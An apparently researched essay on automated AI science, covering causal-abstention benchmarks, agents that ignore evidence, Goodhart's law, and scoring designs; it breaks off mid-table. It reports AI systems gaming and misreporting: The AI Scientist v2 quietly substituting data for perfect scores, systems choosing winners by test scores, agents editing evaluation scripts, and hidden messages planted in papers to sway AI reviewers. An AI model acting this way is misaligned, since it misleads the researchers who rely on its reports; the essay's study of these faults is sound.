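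CausalDS is also easier than real research because its stories mention the hidden causes, whereas the hospital's records did not mention the infection that nobody had tested for. Its answering instructions also include a way to abstain. CausalDS therefore tests whether a model draws the right conclusion once it has been told the causal structure.

### Designs from real studies

Real studies leave more for the analyst to work out. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets, taken from three textbooks and 73 published papers, mostly in political science. For each question, a model has to specify a research design and then estimate the effect with a standard error. The two parts are scored separately to distinguish models that choose an invalid design from those that choose a valid one but make a coding mistake.

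A leading language model named the right general strategy for 81 percent of the questions but got the whole design right for only 38 percent. So more than half of the designs with the right strategy had a mistake elsewhere. For example, a model might correctly propose comparing candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost, but then adjust for donations they received afterwards. Winning affects those donations, so this would be the same mistake as adjusting for a consequence of the protein in the hospital example.

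Some of the failures are probably less serious, because a model also fails if it mislabels the group whose average effect it is estimating. The benchmark can't show how often models claim more than the evidence supports, because Sawarni and colleagues chose papers with a clear and defensible design, and every question has an answer. But it does show that naming the right method is weak evidence of a valid analysis.

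### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent may also discover a reason to stop only after it has started work. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of general tasks, such as managing files and booking travel. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated tools and documents, but one contains a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead. In one changed task, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a privacy policy. The file is marked 2024, but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025, so the agent should stop and ask. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the ordinary task and declines the changed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

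On average, the 17 models completed 81 percent of the ordinary tasks but declined only 59 percent of the changed ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. Conflicting evidence, as in the briefing, was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, where the models averaged 28 percent.

Tasks where the problem comes to light only during the work most resemble scientific work. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already shown the agent the warning sign. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. Seven models, for example, cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

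### What agents do with the evidence they collect

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions by adding chemicals to a simulated solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. According to the paper, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of traces (the records of their reasoning and actions), and in 26 percent they revised a belief that evidence had refuted.

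These percentages come from a sample of 626 traces, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled in two passes. In the first, it marked the steps that stated a hypothesis, ran a test, produced evidence, interpreted a result or settled on an answer. In the second, it drew arrows between related steps, such as from a result to a hypothesis it contradicts. Software then searched the diagrams for patterns.

Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver, adds chloride and sees no white solid form. If it then adopts a new hypothesis, the diagram has an arrow from the old one to the new one, and the trace counts as a revision after refutation. If it never uses the result, the trace counts as ignoring evidence. If it recognizes the conflict but does nothing to resolve it, the trace contains an unresolved contradiction.

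Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and accepted about 96 percent of them. That is reassuring, although accepting a suggested label is easier than arriving at it independently.

The two headline figures are less bad than they sound. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent leaves even one result unused, so agents that run more tests have more chances to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in 81 percent of its traces, compared with 35 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. But it also revised its beliefs after a refutation much more often, in 41 percent of traces compared with 13 percent. The revision rate shouldn't be expected to approach 100 percent, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

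Unresolved contradictions, a more direct sign of trouble, appeared in 23 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 8 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the paper's appendix is inconsistent. Its text gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of revision after refutation as 4 percent, but its table gives 41 percent.

In domains where the agent had to infer something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution, 63 percent of traces contained a hypothesis that the agent never tested. Across all domains, agents used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7 percent of traces. In the two chemistry domains that required this kind of inference, the chance that an agent would succeed on every one of four to six attempts was below 5 percent.

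Ríos-García and colleagues blame the language models rather than the scaffold, the program that prompts a model and runs its tools. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent. They conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix the problem and that developers must train models to reason differently.

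That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because it rests on a comparison of only two generic scaffolds, neither of which required the agent to update its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a similar planning-style agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on belief updates. EpiCompass, which requires belief updates, outperformed systems that don't. A scaffold may help more when it requires steps the model would otherwise skip.

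### Removing or reversing the evidence

The models in that study are old by the standards of late 2026. In a newer experiment, from October, Zhang and Li (2026, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*) tested for the same weakness by altering the data files for 18 questions about single-cell data from an existing benchmark. In some versions they removed the evidence for the right answer, for example by deleting a gene. In others they made the data support a different answer, for example by swapping the readings of two genes.

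Agents using Claude models answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83 percent correctly with no data at all. In just 41 percent of cases, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and also followed the evidence when it was reversed. One agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after the researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer.

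The agent's answer is partly defensible. PECAM1 does identify endothelial cells, and the question offered a fixed list of options. A biologist who saw the reversed data might also suspect a mislabelled file before doubting an established fact. But a biologist who kept the old belief for this reason should say so, and an automated science system should not present an answer from memory as a finding from new data.

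When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with neutral labels in ten tasks about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could therefore read the data, but the result suggests that they often overrule it with what they already know. This does little harm when accepted knowledge is correct, but it would be a serious problem for a system meant to find errors in that knowledge.

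### Whether more capable models do better

If greater capability were enough, newer models should abstain more accurately than older ones. CausalDS includes an older and a newer model from three developers. This table gives the percentage of abstention decisions that each got right, counting both kinds of error:

| Older model → newer model | Realistic exam (%) | Hard exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | 72.5 → 95.8 | 72.7 → 99.4 |
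| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.4 → 52.1 | 56.8 → 84.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 54.6 → 34.4 | 74.2 → 48.6 |

All three newer models scored higher overall on the realistic exam than their predecessors. OpenAI's became almost perfect at abstaining, and Anthropic's improved at it a great deal on the hard exam, where safety refusals did not interfere. But Kimi K3 was much worse at abstaining than Kimi K2.6 on both exams, so a developer can improve a model in other ways while making it worse at this.

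The results from AGENTABSTAIN are also mixed. Newer Claude and Gemini models declined more of the tasks they should have declined, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them. A given model was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the changed task in a pair when it had succeeded at the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues conclude that better task-solving alone will not close the gap. The newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study could not have detected an improvement like GPT-6 Astra's.

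GPT-6 Astra's exam results show that the gap can close, at least when the causal structure is stated and abstaining is an accepted answer. They are weaker evidence that builders can do without special objectives, because they don't show why Astra abstains so well. The cause may be better reasoning in general, but OpenAI may also have rewarded abstaining during training, in which case Astra's success would be an argument for such objectives. The results also don't show what Astra would do if it were given the hospital's table without the story. To abstain then, it would have to think of a hidden common cause that nobody had mentioned, when the user had asked only how many illnesses the treatment would prevent.

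## What happens when a measurable score stands in for discovery

A model that abstains as reliably as GPT-6 Astra would remove one source of unsupported findings, but the search itself is another. A system that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one can end up with a false finding even if every step of its reasoning was sound.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual short form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has at least a close parallel in research done with AI.

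### Four ways for a score to fail

The simplest mechanism is selection on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone and gets some tall people who can't play. Similarly, suppose a search scores each program by its true quality, which averages 0, plus a random error, and both have a variance of 1. The program with the top score is probably good and probably also lucky. In a search of 1,000 programs, its score will average about 4.6, twice its average quality of about 2.3. The search has still found a program much better than average.

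Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends on how likely extreme errors are. For example, one program in 1,000 might have a bug that gives it a higher score than any program without the bug can reach, even though it is otherwise of average quality.

| Programs tried | Quality of top scorer without bugs | Chance that a program with the bug wins | Quality of top scorer with bugs |
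|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Searching harder helps at first, but eventually the search finds little except bugs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. Battery materials could show the strong form. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri point out in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) that solids containing ions such as iodide conduct lithium well but tend to be chemically unstable in a battery. A search for conductivity alone would favour those solids.

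A score can also fail when it tracks the goal in ordinary cases but the search moves on to unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. The disputed crystals that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted probably include many failures of this kind.

In the causal version, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. For example, adding lysine turned out to make yeast hardier, so anyone who had lowered it based on the Chalmers laboratory's old data would probably have been disappointed.

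The last mechanism is gaming by people or programs that benefit from a high score. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) cites a report that researchers hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and a study in which such messages often worked.

### An opportunity for each fault

Luo and colleagues tested whether two open-source automated science systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, commit the faults that inflate scores in human research. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In this task, a program takes a row of coloured shapes and predicts whether a hidden rule accepts it. For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

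The researchers first tested how the systems choose benchmarks. They offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and in shuffled order, and asked each system to pick four. They also listed the best existing accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list in 82 percent of runs, which a random choice would do about once in 4,845 attempts. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it could not see the existing accuracies, but 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest level when it could.

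One test for data leakage involved flipping 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80 or 70 percent, so a score above that limit would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory did this. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97 percent in a fourth. It had replaced the data with its own or used only part of it, and its papers sometimes failed to say so. Agent Laboratory made undisclosed substitutions in two runs, one of which beat the limit by one percentage point.

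Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick routes to a high score. This could explain the perfect results, although Agent Laboratory's logs record a more ordinary reason, that smaller or simpler data made the work faster. The paper would mislead readers in either case.

To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then mislabelled some test rows so that one measure came out lower. Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

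The most worrying result concerned selection after the fact. Both systems have a step that compares experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the test scores. Researchers are supposed to choose between models using validation data, so the reversal should have changed nothing. The table shows how often each system picked the experiments at the two extremes, in 200 trials per condition:

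| Experiment picked | Agent Laboratory, original → reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

In an honest experiment, the program with the worst validation score would rarely have the best test score, so these figures don't estimate how often real projects go wrong. They show that both systems use test scores to choose a winner, which is selection on noise. This exaggerates the winner's score, and the effect is larger when the test set is smaller. If five programs are all truly 70 percent accurate, the best test score among them will be about half a percentage point too high with 10,000 test cases, the number used here, and about 5 points too high with 100. A system that compares hundreds of programs on a small test set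 would exaggerate the score more.

### What peer review can show

The AI Scientist's best-known result is the paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. Its three referees gave it 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. The referees knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The organizers said they would most likely have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

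People filtered the system's output at each stage but did not edit the paper. They chose three papers that fit the workshop's topic, had working code that matched the idea, and were correctly formatted. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop that collects them. This paper, at least, therefore did not succeed by reporting an inflated score.

One accepted paper out of three is weak evidence about the system's general quality. If each paper had only a 20 percent chance, at least one would still be accepted about half the time. The developers reviewed the three papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent of submissions. They list errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults.

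Acceptance shows that experienced readers found the paper competent. It is much weaker evidence that the findings are true, because referees mostly judge the text and seldom repeat the experiments. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the four faults they study in papers by the two systems. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code. Human referees might do better, but they also miss errors. Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

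The Automated Reviewer is about as accurate as human committees, but it makes different errors. It approved 52 percent of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while the comparable figure for human committees was 17 percent. A system optimized for its verdict could therefore raise its rating by writing more papers of the kind it wrongly approves. Yamada and colleagues found that newer language models produce better papers, but that finding also relies on the Automated Reviewer's ratings.

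### Accurate statements and interpretations

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, used a more direct measure, the share of a system's statements that experts can confirm. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours, analysing data and reading papers. It then writes reports that link each statement to code or a publication. Experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or publications behind them. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

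| Kind of statement | Accurate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4 |

Kosmos was least accurate in its interpretations, which are the statements most like discoveries. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Overall accuracy would also make a poor target, because adding 100 more data-analysis statements of the usual accuracy would have raised it to about 82 percent without improving the interpretations.

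Experts counted a statement as accurate if they could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature. That is a sensible test of a calculation, but reproducing an analysis doesn't show that the data could answer the question. In one project, Kosmos analysed mouse brains that cooling had protected from injury. Like a research team whose work was still unpublished, it concluded that the cold brains were recycling more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos went further than the team and concluded that the brains were not also making more from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this finding was not definitive, because the data recorded the amount of each substance at one moment and not how quickly the brain was producing it.

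### The dispute over 2.2 million crystals

GNoME was very successful by its own measure. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it searched for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Neural networks picked promising candidates, quantum-mechanical calculations gave their energies, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of candidates with known structures that passed the calculation rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable, which Merchant and colleagues called an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials.

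Cheetham and Seshadri replied that a new material should be possible to make, more than a trivial variation on a known compound, and useful for something. They found little evidence of compounds that met all three conditions. About 11 percent of the published entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. They also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure.

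Their most serious objection is to the energy calculation, which describes a crystal at absolute zero and leaves out entropy. Entropy favours disorder at the temperatures where chemists make compounds. For a compound of terbium and samarium, two metals that behave almost identically, the calculation puts each metal in its own regular positions. In a real crystal the two would almost certainly be mixed at random, so the supposedly new compound would be a variant of a familiar one. The list contains many such cases. This looks like a failure of extrapolation, because disorder matters little in compounds of two very different elements but a great deal in the mixtures of similar elements that GNoME often proposed.

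In *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that it had deliberately used known structures with different elements, and that scientists around the world had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

GNoME worked from databases as they stood in March 2021. Chemists elsewhere have since made and reported 736 structures that match ones GNoME found independently. That is only 0.2 percent of the list, but nobody has tried to make most of the others, so the figure is little evidence of how many would fail. The 736 are not a fair sample either, because chemists tend to attempt compounds they expect to be able to make. Ten random entries are also too few to show how common new types of structure are. If a quarter of the list had them, a sample of ten would miss them all about 6 percent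 of the time.

Cheetham and Seshadri themselves expect the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, and they consider the underlying approach sound. Much of the disagreement is about whether a compound calculated to be stable counts as a discovery. Trying to synthesize a random sample of the entries would show how often the calculation is right, but not whether the compounds are useful.

Researchers can disagree about whether a compound is new even after a lab has made it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 new compounds from its first 17 days of operation in 2023. An outside group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave analysed the products and concluded that none was a new material. A-Lab's researchers responded by disputing what "novelty" meant, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University.

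### Which questions scientists ask

A score can also influence what people choose to study. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the McNamara fallacy, which means measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. A battery researcher with an AI system might look for a solid that conducts lithium well, because software can compute conductivity. It is harder to score whether the solid could be manufactured or recycled.

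The largest study of AI's effect on research topics, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

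One study measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Random batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they built on each other's work less often. AI use was concentrated on topics with plenty of data.

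Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, although the gap remained among scientists with similar early careers. The narrowing is also small. AI papers were 4.63 percent narrower than other papers, but they make up less than 1 percent of the total, so this doesn't mean science as a whole narrowed by that much. Most of the AI in the study was also conventional machine learning that people used as a tool. Still, the findings are what one would expect if scientists moved toward problems where AI could quickly produce publishable results.

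### Human scientists chase scores too

Defenders of automated science can fairly reply that people have always done this. Psychologists were p-hacking long before language models could write papers, journals prefer positive results, and universities count publications and citations when they hire. People can also misjudge what deserves to be published. Bisht and colleagues recall that when Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, other scientists were hostile because the accepted theory ruled it out. He won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later.

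AI-generated hypotheses have also held up in experiments. Besides the 736 crystals, the Chalmers robots confirmed the predicted interaction between arginine and caffeine in yeast. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) mention quantum optics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. They argue that the same kind of search produces both discoveries and exploits, so builders cannot simply suppress surprising results. A more recent system, Robin, proposed a drug for a condition that causes vision loss, suggested experiments to test it and analysed the data, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

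These examples are good evidence that a search guided by an imperfect score can find true things. In the confirmed cases, something other than the score also tested the result. People also played a large part in these successes. Bisht and colleagues point out that human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success for Robin, Kosmos and GNoME.

The comparison with human scientists also leaves out the scale of the search. In the example of the buggy programs, someone who tries ten can trust the score and lose almost nothing, but a system that tries 10,000 learns nothing about quality from it. Human scientists also risk their careers if they invent data, whereas an AI system has no career to risk, as Thais and colleagues note.

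### Weak systems or poor objectives

Some of these faults will probably disappear as models improve. Agent Laboratory's tendency to pick the first four datasets has nothing to do with maximizing a score. In seven of its 20 runs on the mislabelled data, its accuracy was below 54 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which is far weaker than today's models. A better model would be more likely to follow instructions about which data and measures to use, and it might interpret results more accurately than Kosmos did in 2025.

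A more capable system would not fix a selection step that rewards high test scores. It would generate more candidates and could find more ways to score well, so its scores might become more exaggerated until someone hid the test results from the selection step. GNoME has a similar problem with disorder. Even a perfect optimizer would place terbium and samarium in separate positions, because that arrangement scores better in the calculation.

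In other cases, the cause is harder to identify. Nobody knows whether The AI Scientist v2 replaced its data to get a perfect score or because it had trouble with the original files. Luo and colleagues could find out by running a current model twice, once with the same selection step and once with a selection step that has no access to scores. If the substitutions stopped only in the second case, the objective would be the cause.

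## How to write an objective that does not reward unsupported claims

When an objective pays for unsupported findings, the builders can write a different one. An obvious remedy is to score each claim on several aims and add up the results. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, sketches an objective of this kind:

score = α × predictive gain + β × information gain + γ × causal scope + δ × novelty − λ × complexity − μ × cost − ν × overclaiming

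The Greek letters are weights that someone must choose. Predictive gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the test data under the hypothesis to that under a baseline. Overclaiming is how far the evidence for a claim falls short of what it needs, or zero if the claim has enough.

### Adding the aims together

When an objective adds up scores for several aims, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose reviewers grade two claims from 0 to 1 on how well they predict and on how defensible the assumptions needed to identify the answer from the evidence are. The second grade is for the assumptions because a question is either identified or not.

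One claim is that lowering the protein in the high group would prevent 200 illnesses. It comes with excellent forecasts (0.95), but it assumes that the two groups of patients differ in nothing else that matters (0.2). The other claim comes from a few months when a protein-lowering drug was scarce, and patients got it or not mostly depending on the week they arrived. That study is small and predicts less well (0.6), but its assumptions are easier to defend (0.5). With equal weights, the scores are

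protein records: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575

drug shortage: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

so the system reports the claim with the weaker causal support. The builders could raise the weight on identification, and anything above about 0.54 reverses this result. But then the same thing happens with other claims. At a weight of 0.6, a claim graded 1.0 for prediction and 0.2 for identification scores 0.52 and beats one graded 0.5 for both.

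Li's penalty for overclaiming helps. If a causal claim needs a grade of 0.5 for identification, the protein claim falls short by 0.3, and a penalty weight of 0.09 is enough to rank it second. However, the predictive gain in Li's formula grows with the amount of test data, while the shortfall does not. Compared with a forecast of 60 percent for everyone, the protein forecasts gain about 0.086 per patient in natural logarithms, which comes to 86 for 1,000 held-out patients and 86,000 for a million. The extra records add no evidence about whether the protein causes the illness, yet with enough of them the gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. Builders can fix this fault by dividing the gain by the number of patients, but accuracy could still make up for missing evidence in the score.

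### Requiring identification first

A gate prevents that trade because the system scores a causal claim only if it meets a standard for identification. If the minimum grade is 0.4, the protein claim gets no score as a causal claim, however good its forecasts are, and the drug-shortage claim wins with 0.55.

Li's paper proposes a gate as well as a sum, under the rule "no claim without license". Evidence licenses a claim if it covers everything that the field requires for a claim of that strength. Li arranges claims on a ladder of seven levels. Three of them, applied to the hospital, look like this:

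| Kind of claim | What Li's ladder requires | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Computational support | Validation on data, baselines, checks for leakage | Protein level predicts illness in patients like these |
| Causal mechanism | Perturbation, causal identification, negative controls | Lowering the protein prevents illness |
| Application | Safety, efficacy, outside validation | Doctors should prescribe a drug that lowers it |

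A claim that fails at one level can still pass at a lower one. Li wants the system to report the strongest version that the evidence supports, so the hospital's system would publish its forecasts and drop the claim of 200 prevented illnesses. If no version passes, the system can still report that it has only a proposal.

With a threshold of 0.1, both of the hospital's claims would pass, and with 0.6, neither would. Li leaves the thresholds to each field and wants evaluators who are independent of the system, because a language model that judges its own claims is likely to repeat the mistakes that produced them. The people who set the threshold should probably do so before the search starts, since an exciting result could tempt them to lower it. Their own success should not depend on how many discoveries the system reports.

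Even an independent gate makes mistakes, and a large search will find them. If the gate wrongly passes one unidentified claim in 20, a system that submits 1,000 such claims will get about 50 through, and the ones with the most impressive forecasts will then score highest. So the builders have to make the gate more accurate when the system can try more often, or limit the number of submissions.

A system could also pass a carelessly designed gate by assuming whatever it needs. For example, the effect of the protein is identified if one assumes that no hidden cause exists. A useful gate must therefore check whether an assumption is credible, and the system must report the assumption along with the claim.

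### Combining many rankings

Both designs require someone to decide in advance what to measure. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let the objectives change during the search and combine the rankings those objectives produce.

They tested this on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a computer must set each of many variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds, each involving three variables. The goal was a program that solves large puzzles quickly. It is easy to pick a bad objective here, because testing on large puzzles takes a lot of computing time, and a program that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000.

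Language-model agents wrote the programs, and another agent kept writing new objectives. By the end there were 414 programs and 42 objectives. Each objective ranked all the programs. To measure how far two objectives agreed, the system used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of programs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The weight of each objective was

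weight ∝ median agreement with the other objectives × 0.9^age

where age counts the rounds since an agent wrote it, and a negative median counts as zero. The final ranking was a weighted average of each program's ranks. A reviewing agent could also raise or lower the weights after comparing the objectives with the research goal.

On new puzzles built around a known solution, the program that came first in this ranking needed far fewer steps than the researchers' original program, even after they had tuned the original separately. With 1,810 variables, it needed a median of about 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for the original. With 2,560 variables, it needed a median of 655,000, while the original had solved fewer than half the puzzles after 25 million, a difference of more than 38 times. On a hard set of puzzles that were not built around a known solution, the new program was slower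 than the tuned original.

It is less clear that combining the rankings was what helped. Zhang and colleagues also ran searches with other objectives and recorded the largest puzzles on which a program succeeded more than half the time. Every search started from a program that could manage 453 variables. These are some of the results:

| Objective guiding the search | Largest size reached |
|---|---|
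| Combined rankings with a reviewing agent | 1,280 |
| Combined rankings without one | 905 |
| One fixed objective written by an expert, first run | 2,560 |
| The same expert objective, second run | 640 |
| Share of 320-variable puzzles solved | 453 |

The original search with combined rankings had reached 1,810. The expert's single objective produced the fastest program of all in one run and stalled early in the other. There are too few runs to tell which approach is better on average. The score in the last row failed because it stops improving once a program can solve puzzles of that size. That search also had fewer attempts than the others.

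The better evidence for combining rankings comes from a program that the expert's objective overrated. This objective fitted a curve to each program's results and extrapolated to 2,000 variables. It ranked one program second out of 414, although nobody had tested that program beyond 320 variables, and put a program that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables sixth. In the combined ranking, the program tested only up to 320 variables fell to 172nd, because many of the other objectives rewarded the puzzle sizes a program had actually solved. Builders of automated science systems want something close to this demotion, since the program's high score rested on a claim that the tests did not support.

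But agreement can also reinforce a shared mistake, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In their study, a group of 23 similar objectives held 74 percent of the weight, and 90 percent after the reviewing agent's adjustments. Suppose four of the hospital's objectives measure predictive accuracy in slightly different ways and agree with one another at 0.8, while a fifth measures identification and agrees with each of the others at −0.2. The median agreement is 0.8 for each predictive objective and −0.2 for identification. The negative median counts as zero, so the one objective that could have caught the unsupported claim would get no weight.

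Combined rankings therefore work best once every causal claim on the list has met the standard. People can then reasonably trade the remaining aims, such as accuracy, scope and cost, against each other, and combining rankings helps protect the choice from the quirks of any single score. The system must also be unable to alter the scoring code. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues' agents changed the evaluation scripts and picked out favourable results.

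### When declining to answer should pay

A gate may turn down every claim that a system has. The system then needs a reason to say so rather than dress up a guess. Suppose it gets 1 point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its confidence in an answer is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c × (1 − p)

which is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c)

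The penalty therefore sets the confidence that an answer needs:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy, under which guessing never lowers the score. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, a system that is 90 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, so training on this score should teach it to answer less often.

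This works only if the confidence is about the question being asked. When the hospital's system says that a patient with high protein is ill, it is right 80 percent of the time, which is high enough to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Whether lowering the protein would prevent illness is a separate question. Somebody who starts with even odds between model A, in which the protein causes the illness, and model B, in which an infection causes both, still has even odds after reading the records. Answering "yes" with 50 percent confidence has an expected score of −1, but a system that reused the 80 percent from its forecasts would calculate an expected score of 0.2 and answer.

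Grading more forecasts can't correct this mistake, because the forecasts were accurate. The builders have to train and test the system on causal questions whose answers they know. They could use simulated worlds, or finished trials whose results they keep from the system. Some of the questions should have no identified answer, as in CausalDS.

### Why needless abstention should cost something

A system that always abstains scores 0 under this rule. If a system is rarely more than 75 percent confident, its best policy is to abstain, even when a better analysis of the same data would have settled the question.

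One solution is to charge a points for abstaining when the evidence does determine the answer. For a question that the system knows to be answerable, the threshold falls to

(c − a) / (1 + c)

Penalizing a system for declining to answer an answerable question lowers the confidence it needs before it should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. With no penalty for declining, the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.75. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 0.70, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.50. If the penalty were as large as the one for a wrong answer, the system should answer everything, so the penalty should be small. Applying it also requires somebody who knows which questions were answerable, which is easy for an exam writer and often impossible in real research.

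Another solution is to ask for a range instead of allowing a bare refusal. The weighted interval score, which ERA used for its COVID-19 forecasts, is built from a simpler score that suits this purpose. For a 95 percent range, the cost is

width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Here are the costs of four possible reports about the protein's effect, which is 0.4 in model A and 0 in model B:

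| Reported effect | Cost if A is true | Cost if B is true |
|---|---|---|
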